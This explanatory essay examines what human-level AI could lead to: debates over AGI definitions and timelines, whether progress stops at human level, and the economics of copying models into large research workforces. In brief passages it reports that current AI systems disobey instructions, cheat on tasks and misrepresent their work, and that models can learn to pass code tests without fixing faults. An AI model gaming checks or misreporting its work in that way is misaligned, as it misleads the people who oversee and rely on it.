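# What Human-Level AI Would Make Possible Next: Copying, Faster Research and Self-Improvement

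## What human-level AI means and the three changes it might bring

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work skilled people do, about as well as they do it, including research on AI itself. Most companies and researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they define the term differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some people regard human-level AI as the field's goal and more or less its endpoint. Others expect it to start a larger change, because an AI system is software, and its owners can copy it, run it faster and use it to develop its successors.

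In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that machines would surpass people soon after they began to think. In the mid-1960s, the statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines.

### A threshold nobody agrees on

The "general" in AGI distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. The term seems to date back to at least 1997, although *Do we already have AGI?*, by the writer Benjamin Todd, credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing it around 2007. *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by METR, a group that tests AI systems, quotes a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security that describes systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.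 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months. This is close to what "human-level AI" means here.

Any such threshold is hard to apply because abilities don't rise together. A system can be far above people in one field and below them in another, a profile that researchers call jagged. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of jobs at a computer's command line. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, so the gap is only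 suggestive. Scores on a single test can also vary with the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a series of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from each request to the next.

*A Definition of AGI* measures this unevenness. It compares AI systems with a "well-educated adult" across ten domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and the later GPT-5 scored 57%, with an especially large gap in long-term memory storage. Both are now well behind the most capable models. Because the overall score is an average, a system could score 90% and still lack an ability that a particular job requires.

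Astra's release set off a public argument over whether AGI had arrived. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", though he granted that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports some of the objections. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticized OpenAI's wording, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, or at what. Sam Altman, OpenAI's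 chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society points out, and no generally accepted test exists, so two people could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Two forecasts from one laboratory

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), have both defined human-level AI and predicted when it will arrive. Legg's scale starts with minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and superintelligence goes beyond that. Under Legg's proposed test, a system must pass a broad suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of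 people with full access to the system must search for months without finding a weak point.

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg told Hannah Fry in an interview that minimal AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Legg said in September 2026 it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

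Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His test is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, so around 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years. Hassabis expects something like Legg's full AGI at about the time Legg expects the minimal kind. Legg's figures in the Fry interview would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034.

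*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study co-written by Legg, sets a very high threshold for superintelligence. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, does not qualify because it excels in only one field.

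The same study places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The median person cannot do AI research, so a system that merely matched one would supply a great deal of cheap office labour but might not be able to improve its successor. However, a system is unlikely to match the median evenly, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. AI research may well be one of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a joint paper by university and company researchers, think AI could take over AI research before most other work, because the work happens on computers, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own workflows best. AI could therefore be improving AI in earnest before people agree that human-level AI has arrived.

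### Models, weights, compute and agents

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with billions or more adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from weights that are close to random. The network guesses what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that would have improved the guess. This repeats over trillions of words. The developer then trains the network further, often on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. When training ends, it saves the weights in a file. That file, together with a comparatively short program to run it, is the trained model. Anyone who has the file can copy it like any other, and each copy has everything the original learned.

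Compute is computing capacity, in practice mostly data centres full of specialised chips. Training compute is used to build a model, and a big training run can take three months or more. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, and the amount a company has determines how many copies can work at once and how fast. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas. A team that thinks it has found a better training method will usually try it on small models before using it on a large one. The same chips can largely do all three jobs, so a company that runs more copies of its model as researchers has fewer chips left for the experiments those researchers want to run.

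A model by itself only turns an input into an output. An AI agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The user sets a goal, and the model proposes a step, such as running a program or opening a web page. Ordinary software carries out the step and feeds the result back to the model, which then proposes another. An agent asked to find out why a shop's website rejects some credit cards might read the code, reproduce the fault, change a line and run the tests again.

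### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is better than nearly everyone at parts of mathematics but still unreliable at some fairly ordinary work. By October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI says an internal model generated the proof, which Astra then formalised and checked. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had not expected a result of that kind until about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By METR's measurements, the best models in April already succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI has moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and it writes most of the code at the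 companies that build it. But Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that Astra fails at some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Todd sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

### Copying, faster research and self-improvement

If a company trains a model that can do nearly every kind of skilled intellectual work, the most immediate change would be that it could be copied. A tax office that needs a thousand extra trained staff in April cannot find them, and would not need them in June. With a human-level model, the office could teach one assistant its rules, start a thousand copies with the same training and memory of past cases, and halt them when the season ended. Copying requires no further progress in AI, only the chips to run the copies.

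Research would go faster if such copies worked on open questions. A patient with a rare disease may be waiting on a handful of specialists who also have other diseases to study and grants to write. Thousands of AI researchers could read everything relevant, propose compounds and plan the trials, although the trials would still be limited by how quickly the human body responds.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. Machine shops have long had a modest version of this loop, since a lathe can cut parts for a more precise lathe. Chan and colleagues mention another example, computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. People supply most of the ideas in those loops, but in AI research, AI would supply a growing share of them.

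These changes would reinforce one another. Suppose a company has enough inference compute to run 1,000 copies of a model as AI researchers, and they find a way to run the model on half the compute. The same chips can then run 2,000 copies to look for the next saving. The copies might instead find a training method that produces a more able model, so that the same number of copies does better work. Research outside AI would also help, because better chips and cheaper electricity would allow more copies to run. Copies doing ordinary paid work would earn the money to buy the chips. But progress wouldn't necessarily accelerate. If halving the compute again takes four times as much research, 2,000 copies will take longer to do it than 1,000 took the first time.

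Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do AI research at expert level, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. This extrapolates recent trends a long way, and Genewein and colleagues add that more advanced models may need much more compute, which would raise costs.

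People disagree about how much of this would happen. Some sceptics think AI progress will stall near human level, while others think the term is ill-defined, because AI's abilities are so uneven that it won't reach human level at any particular moment. Others argue that copying alone would transform the world, even if no model ever became cleverer than the people it matched. Some expect the largest effects to come from research, with science and technology speeding up across many fields at once. Those who take an intelligence explosion seriously think that AI improving AI could compress years of AI progress into months or less. People who see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect change perhaps as profound as the internet brought, but gradual enough for societies to adapt.

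## Whether human level is a stopping point

If AI progress stopped at human level, a company could still run a million copies of a model that matched skilled people, but those copies couldn't start an intelligence explosion. Some sceptics doubt that any system could be far more intelligent than a person. Others accept that one could, but expect decades to pass between human-level AI and anything much beyond it. A machine that far exceeds people at some task is good evidence that such abilities are possible, but much weaker evidence about how soon machines would have them across all tasks.

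### Room above the human range

In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end and the rest open. People tend to picture a much shorter line, from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky argues that these two have brains with the same parts, perhaps with small genetic differences in the tuning, and that both brains differ far more in design from a chimpanzee's. The human brain also evolved for chasing deer and arguing over the meat, and it struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If Einstein did physics with a brain like that, better designs for physics ought to exist.

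The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives physical reasons for the same view in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, whereas an ordinary microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and light in an optical link travels more than a million times faster. Slow signals also limit size. If any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, the brain can occupy only about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system under the same constraint could be as big as a dwarf planet. People can hold only four or five items in working memory, and a skull has room for somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, whereas a data centre can be expanded with more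 buildings.

These figures describe hardware, and a model needs an enormous number of operations to produce each word. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a more practical comparison from a 2025 contest. OpenAI's o4-mini took roughly 5 to 20 minutes on each problem, while the human contestants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. That lead is useful but far smaller than the ten-million-fold gap between neurons and chips. Bostrom's comparison shows that brains are a long way from the physical limits, but it can't show that any particular way of building AI will surpass brains.

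In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that if AI reaches the level of an average human, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. His argument relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If developers reach human level by such a method, they will soon be able to extend it to produce a system above human level. This follows from the definition, so the conclusion depends on whether the method that gets to human level is in fact extendible.

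Some methods of producing human-level intelligence can't easily be improved to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one example because, as Chalmers remarks, having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, is similarly limited, since a more exact simulation of an average brain is still an average brain. Emulations might help in other ways, because they could run faster, work in large groups, or help researchers understand how thinking works. Ordinary programs and learning algorithms look more promising, since engineers nearly always find ways to improve them.

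An opponent could say that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that they are at a local peak with no easy path to greater intelligence. Chalmers sees little reason to accept either idea. An opponent could also say that people happen to be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. That limit would be an odd coincidence if engineers designed AI from scratch, but it is less odd for today's models, which learn mostly from human writing.

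### The imitation ceiling

A language model starts by learning to predict the next words of human text, so training would penalize the model for writing something wiser than the writer did. A perfect predictor would write the way people write. One might therefore expect progress to be quick while a model is much worse than its sources and to level off as it catches up. Text by the best researchers is also scarce, so more data of the usual kind would mostly add examples of ordinary thinking. On this view, training on human text is more like brain emulation, which reproduces human ability, than like a method that could be extended past it.

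The argument has merit, but a model could still exceed any one person, because it learns from specialists in every field and can combine knowledge that no individual has. Epoch AI judges that models already have far more mathematical knowledge than the most erudite mathematician. Human text also records things nobody worked out by thinking, such as experimental results, and predicting a result can take more ability than writing it down.

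The larger problem for the argument is that developers no longer rely on imitation alone. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In one form, the developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can verify. The model makes many attempts, the program marks each one right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The developer repeats this over a great many problems, adding harder ones as the model improves. Nobody has to show the model a solution, and a successful attempt needn't resemble anything a person has written. The developer only needs a way to check answers, which is often much easier than finding them, as it is with a sudoku.

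The board game Go is the clearest example of AI passing human level. DeepMind's early versions of AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. In October 2017 the company revealed AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, with the rules deciding who won. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reports that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. The program surpassed the best human players without learning from their games.

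### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so it is fair to ask for evidence from work that people do for a living. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark provides some. In a 2025 contest, eight teams of four or five people had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 of its problems. The contestants were a mix of outstanding undergraduates and subject specialists. The average team solved 19% of the problems and o4-mini solved 22%, but 35% were solved by at least one team.

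Later that year, GPT-5 seemed to approach a ceiling on FrontierMath, but a newer model passed it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in the three easier tiers with one try at each, and 46% with up to 32 tries. The last doubling, from 16 tries to 32, added only 1.5 percentage points, so more attempts by the same model would have added little. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on those tiers. It also scored 38% on Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that can take experts weeks, compared with 13% for GPT-5 Pro in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

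Scores after June 2026 come from a revised test, so comparing them with earlier scores would exaggerate the progress. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, which raised scores generally. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the revised Tier 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds Astra's score to 98%, so the test can measure almost no further improvement.

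OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which is a reason for caution about its own scores. However, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had kept back and 25% of the ones OpenAI could see, though with so few problems the difference may be chance. Anthropic has no such access, and Fable 5 still scored 88%. The comparison with humans is weaker, because nobody has given a specialist in each field several weeks with the matching Tier 4 problems. The scores therefore don't prove that Astra beats every specialist in their own field. The long-open problems that AI has solved this year are better evidence of that, since no mathematician had solved them.

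Medicine is less tidy than mathematical proof. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials.

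The study compared MAI-DxO with generalists. A hospital would send many of the hardest cases to a specialist or a whole team, and the study doesn't show that MAI-DxO would beat them. Its lead could come largely from knowing a little of what every specialist knows, without reasoning better than any of them about a particular disease. That would still be a striking result, and evidence against a version of the imitation argument in which AI stops at the level of a typical professional. It would be weaker evidence against a version in which AI stops at the level of all the experts combined.

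### Where nothing can mark the answer

Mathematics, programming and games suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the work. According to the summary of Greg Burnham's view in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, anyone writing a reasoning test that models won't quickly master now has to give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or the assumption that human experts do better. This means experts can no longer count on outperforming models on reasoning tasks that are short, text-only and easy to grade.

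Much skilled work isn't like that. A company may not know for years whether its strategy was sound, and even then it can't rerun those years with a different one. Two good historians can read the same archive and disagree about what mattered. A drug trial gives an answer, but slowly, at great expense and only once. Developers can have people or other models grade such work, but the grader's judgement then limits what the model can learn, and some of the imitation problem returns. Even automatic checks can mislead. If the only check is whether code passes certain tests, a model may learn to pass them without fixing the fault, and Chan and colleagues list cheating on tasks among the known failings of current systems. The method also fails on problems so hard that no attempt succeeds, because there is no success to reinforce.

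Skills learned on tasks with checkable answers might carry over to other tasks. ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar game-like environments, offers a little evidence that they do, since a player has to work out the rules and the aim. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of the levels. But each level has a definite way to win, so doing well on them doesn't show that a model has good judgement about a merger or a treaty. There is no comparably clean test of that kind of judgement.

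### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, objects on different grounds. He thinks machines could one day think as people do, but he doesn't think they could have thoughts that people are incapable of following. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, and Deutsch holds that the brain is such a computer. In his view, a machine could therefore have only two hardware advantages over a person, speed and memory. People already add to both with pencil and paper, and might one day do so by connecting hardware to the brain.

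Deutsch says the same of understanding, in passages from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human minds, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch answers that if people couldn't understand those parts even with more speed and memory, some of the world would be inexplicable, and that believing this is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can, and that a true AI would be one too, in effect a person. He doesn't think chatbots are on the way to becoming one, however well they imitate people.

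In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the physicist, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults couldn't do things like total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that in principle they could, unless they had brain damage. He thinks they lack software, by which he means knowledge, culture and the wish to learn, just as someone may never speak Mandarin because they don't want to enough. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, which is easier to explain if hardware matters. Deutsch thought that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat such children might explain the similarity. That may be right, but his account is hard to test because it can attribute any lasting failure to missing software.

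Even if Deutsch is right, universality isn't a reason to expect AI systems to stop at human level in practice. It is a reason to think that people could follow a superintelligent system's explanations, given time. With enough paper, a person could work through a chess program's calculations by hand and arrive at the same excellent move, but it would take centuries. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by results, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of experts, and a large enough lead in speed and memory might satisfy that definition. Deutsch's remedy, adding the same hardware to people, would restore the balance only if someone could actually do it, and Patel doubted that it would be easy.

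### How long the crossing takes

In board games, AI has usually been slow to progress from the level of a weak human player to that of the best. Many readers also took Yudkowsky's long scale to imply that AI would pass from the village idiot to Einstein almost at once, because the two are so close together on it.

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. A beginner rates about 800, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a computer at around 800 in 1957. About 49 years later, in 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human has. By 2020 the best program stood at 3558. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and 47 a year beyond it. These rates are rough, because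 the 1957 rating comes from a chart without a stated source, and computers and people earn their ratings in largely separate pools. Even so, there is no sign that chess programs stopped improving when they reached the level of the best humans, or that they suddenly began improving much faster.

Grace estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human ability at Go, from some time before 1987 to 2017. According to AI Impacts (2020), AI took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, but only three to go from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's at image recognition.

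AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites crossings like these as evidence against the idea that the human range is narrow. It also disputes the argument from anatomy, which holds that people with similar brains should perform similarly. A machine with one broken part may not run at all, even though its design is almost the same as a working one's, and similar brains can likewise perform very differently. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

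There are two arguments for a narrow human range. A chess beginner usually hasn't studied, so the distance from beginner to champion reflects practice as well as intelligence. And the decades that programs took to cover that distance include the time their programmers spent waiting for better ideas and faster chips. In a single training run lasting weeks, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to play that no person could match. How long AI takes to cross the human range depends heavily on whether people already have a method that works. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from village idiot to Einstein, but he still holds to his claim about how much room lies above human level.

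AI seems to have crossed the range of human ability faster in recent cases than in earlier ones. In mathematics, it went from the level of an average contest team to nearly full marks on FrontierMath in about a year and a half, though a revision of the test makes that progress look slightly faster than it was. It also passed most people in mathematics well before it could do some ordinary jobs. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that AGI will be a single threshold because of this unevenness. "Soon after human level" therefore has no single starting date, since AI has become superhuman in some fields before reaching human level in others.

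Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, go further in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing, but they dispute that crossing a line called AGI would have consequences of its own. They argue that AGI would have no moment like the Manhattan Project's bomb test, which clearly worked and had immediate effects on the world. Companies would still have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise before much changed, and people would still decide how much power to give the systems. For example, a diagnostic program that outscores physicians in simulated cases can't order a real blood test until a hospital allows it.

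Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think that superintelligence would closely follow AGI. They wrote in 2025, after OpenAI released its o3 model, that AI was already doing a significant part of AI research, but that progress was still limited by computing costs, the need for real-world data, and researchers' tendency to crowd around fashionable ideas. Models have improved enormously since, but that doesn't by itself refute them, because they were predicting limits on speed and consequences. Chalmers only needs "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable too. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement. They want early-warning systems that look for it directly, since it could begin before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived, or long afterwards.

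## Copying: how one trained system becomes a workforce

Every new surgeon needs more than a decade of training, but a company that has trained one AI system to do a skilled job can get a second by loading the same weights onto more chips. The copy will be no cleverer than the original. Still, most organisations have more work than their competent staff can do, so a large supply of even ordinary professionals would change what they could attempt.

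### What a copy costs

The developer pays for training once, and after that each copy costs only the compute it runs on. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and running one copy for a year costs $10,000. A single copy's first year of work would cost just over $1 billion. With a million copies, each one's share of the training cost would be $1,000, so its first year would cost $11,000. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), expected sellers of copied labour to charge well above the running cost to recover what they had spent on training, much as software companies do with programs.

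Models are already cheap to run for work they can do. In an example from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a software engineer spends an hour fixing code, which costs the employer $50 to $100. If GPT-5 could do the same job, running it would cost $1 to $10.

Copying also reduces the need for teaching. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so a copy that learns a client's unusual filing system on Monday won't have that knowledge in its weights on Tuesday, but it can write notes that every other copy can read. The developer can also train a new version on records of work from many copies, and every copy of that version will have whatever skill the training produced, whereas a firm with a thousand human recruits has to teach each of them. Epoch AI suggests that millions of copies could acquire missing skills very quickly if they learned on the job and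 pooled the results. How well this would work depends on the skill. Notes can explain a filing system, but they are probably much less useful for conveying when a nervous client wants reassurance.

A company can also pause a copy and save it, because the files containing its weights and a record of what it has read and done so far are all it needs to carry on. An agent could spend a morning reading a large codebase, and its owner could then start fifty copies from that point, have each try a different repair, and keep the best one. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a short essay in *Science*, describes agents that already work roughly like this. An agent with a complicated task starts new copies of itself, gives them separate parts of the job and combines the results. A human manager would have to find fifty people first and explain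 the codebase to all of them.

### Counting researchers in tokens

A language model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. It also reasons in tokens, so the number of tokens a company's chips can produce in a day roughly measures how much thinking its models can do. Dividing that number by the tokens a model needs to do one person's daily work gives an estimate of how many people's work the models could do.

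Chan and colleagues do this for AI researchers. They estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to produce on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that as a researcher's workday. The sum is then

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers,

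or 20 million. They allow for the 500,000 being wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

Their method comes from Epoch AI, which made a similar estimate for workers in general in 2025 and estimated the number of tokens per day in two ways. The first used computing power. OpenAI seemed at the time to have the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for running its models. Those chips could perform around 10²⁵ operations a day, and GPT-5 probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used customer demand. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, make 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for software that uses the model directly makes 20 trillion.

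The number of tokens in a person's workday is much less certain. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would let OpenAI run 80 million workers. But a model may need more words than a person for the same work. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined these approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

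Other methods give lower figures. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as some researchers assume, the same chips could match only about 100,000 brains. Nobody really knows how much computing a brain does, so this method is hardly firmer than counting tokens. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimates from market prices that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, 480,000 chips running nonstop would do about 2.9 million eight-hour workdays of work each day. That is within the range Chan and colleagues give, but caseymilkweed also uses token counts from AI research tasks, so the agreement isn't very strong confirmation.

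### What an expert-level copy would cost to run

All these figures are based on models that can't yet replace the people they are compared with. Chan and colleagues say they assume expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's, but that assumption could easily be wrong. Their figure of 500,000 tokens is the amount models wrote during a working day's run, and a model can write that much without achieving what an expert would in a day. A system that could match the expert might have to think for longer. It might also be a larger model that uses more compute per token, which their range doesn't separately account for.

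OpenAI's spending on its own research offers a rough check. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, a researcher-day of 500,000 tokens would cost $5. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. If $5 bought a day of expert research, the median researcher would have had the help of more than 120 experts.

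OpenAI's researchers don't seem to have had anything like that. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, not output. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. There are several possible reasons for the gap. Newer models may cost more per token, customers pay for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and some of the money goes on failed attempts. But these would all apply, to some extent, to a workforce of automated researchers too.

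If a day of expert-level research costs $600 instead of $5, and prices roughly follow compute, the 20 million researchers shrink to about 170,000. At $7,000 a day, there would be about 14,000. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of all the leading AI companies at around 10,000, many of whom aren't researchers. The estimate that one company could run tens of millions of expert researchers therefore depends heavily on the assumed cost, but even at $7,000 a day it could run more than these companies now employ, provided that the systems become experts at all. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, also gave lower figures, forecasting that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

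Costs could also fall quickly after the first expert-level system appeared. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. Even at the slowest rate, a day that cost $600 would cost about $67 a year later. They calculate that if efficiency keeps improving at its present pace, a fully automated research workforce could grow 100-fold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

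The estimate also assumes that the chips are free to do research, but they are already in use serving customers. Epoch AI's second token count, based on the messages OpenAI was already exchanging with customers, comes to about as many tokens as the whole workforce estimate uses. A company that put all of its inference compute into automated research would have none left to sell. If it used a tenth for research, Chan and colleagues' 20 million researchers would become 2 million, and the 170,000 would become 17,000. The researchers would also need chips for their experiments. But a company might well turn customers away if it thought the research was worth more, and it could buy more chips. OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $6 billion to $13 billion a year between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

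A workforce of this size would matter less outside AI research. Seven million workers is a small fraction of the billions of people who have jobs, as Epoch AI points out, and it wouldn't be enough to transform the world economy even if each could fully replace a person. Adding a few million workers would make the field of AI research hundreds of times larger, but would barely increase the number of office workers.

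### Fewer copies, running faster

If each copy wrote 80 tokens a second without stopping, 1.4 million copies could do the work of 20 million researchers. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about eight tokens a second. Each copy would produce about 7 million tokens a day, equal to 14 of Chan and colleagues' researcher-days.

An operator can, within limits, run fewer copies at higher speed. Chips usually produce the most tokens when they work on many requests together, but each request then takes longer. Giving a few copies more of the hardware speeds them up but lowers the total output. The better choice depends on the work. If a proof has a hundred steps and each depends on the one before, a copy that thinks ten times as fast could finish in a tenth of the time, whereas ten copies at normal speed would mostly be waiting for each other. For reading 10,000 medical records,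 ten copies at normal speed will do just as well as the fast one.

Hanson expected very fast minds to find the rest of the world slow. At first, they would work with ordinary people and manage machines that ran at ordinary speeds, so the fastest hardware often wouldn't be worth its price. It would become worthwhile as more of the people and processes around them sped up. An AI doing research is in much the same position if it plans an experiment in ten seconds and then waits a week for the result.

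### Copying a brain

Hanson's 1994 essay was about uploads, now more often called whole-brain emulations, rather than trained models. He thought computers might match the brain's processing power long before anyone knew how to write an intelligent program. Meanwhile, researchers might learn how each small part of the brain responds to its neighbours. They could then take a brain apart, record every part and connection, and run it as software. Hanson thought people could move a mind to a computer without understanding how the mind works, much as programmers sometimes move an old program they don't understand to a new machine.

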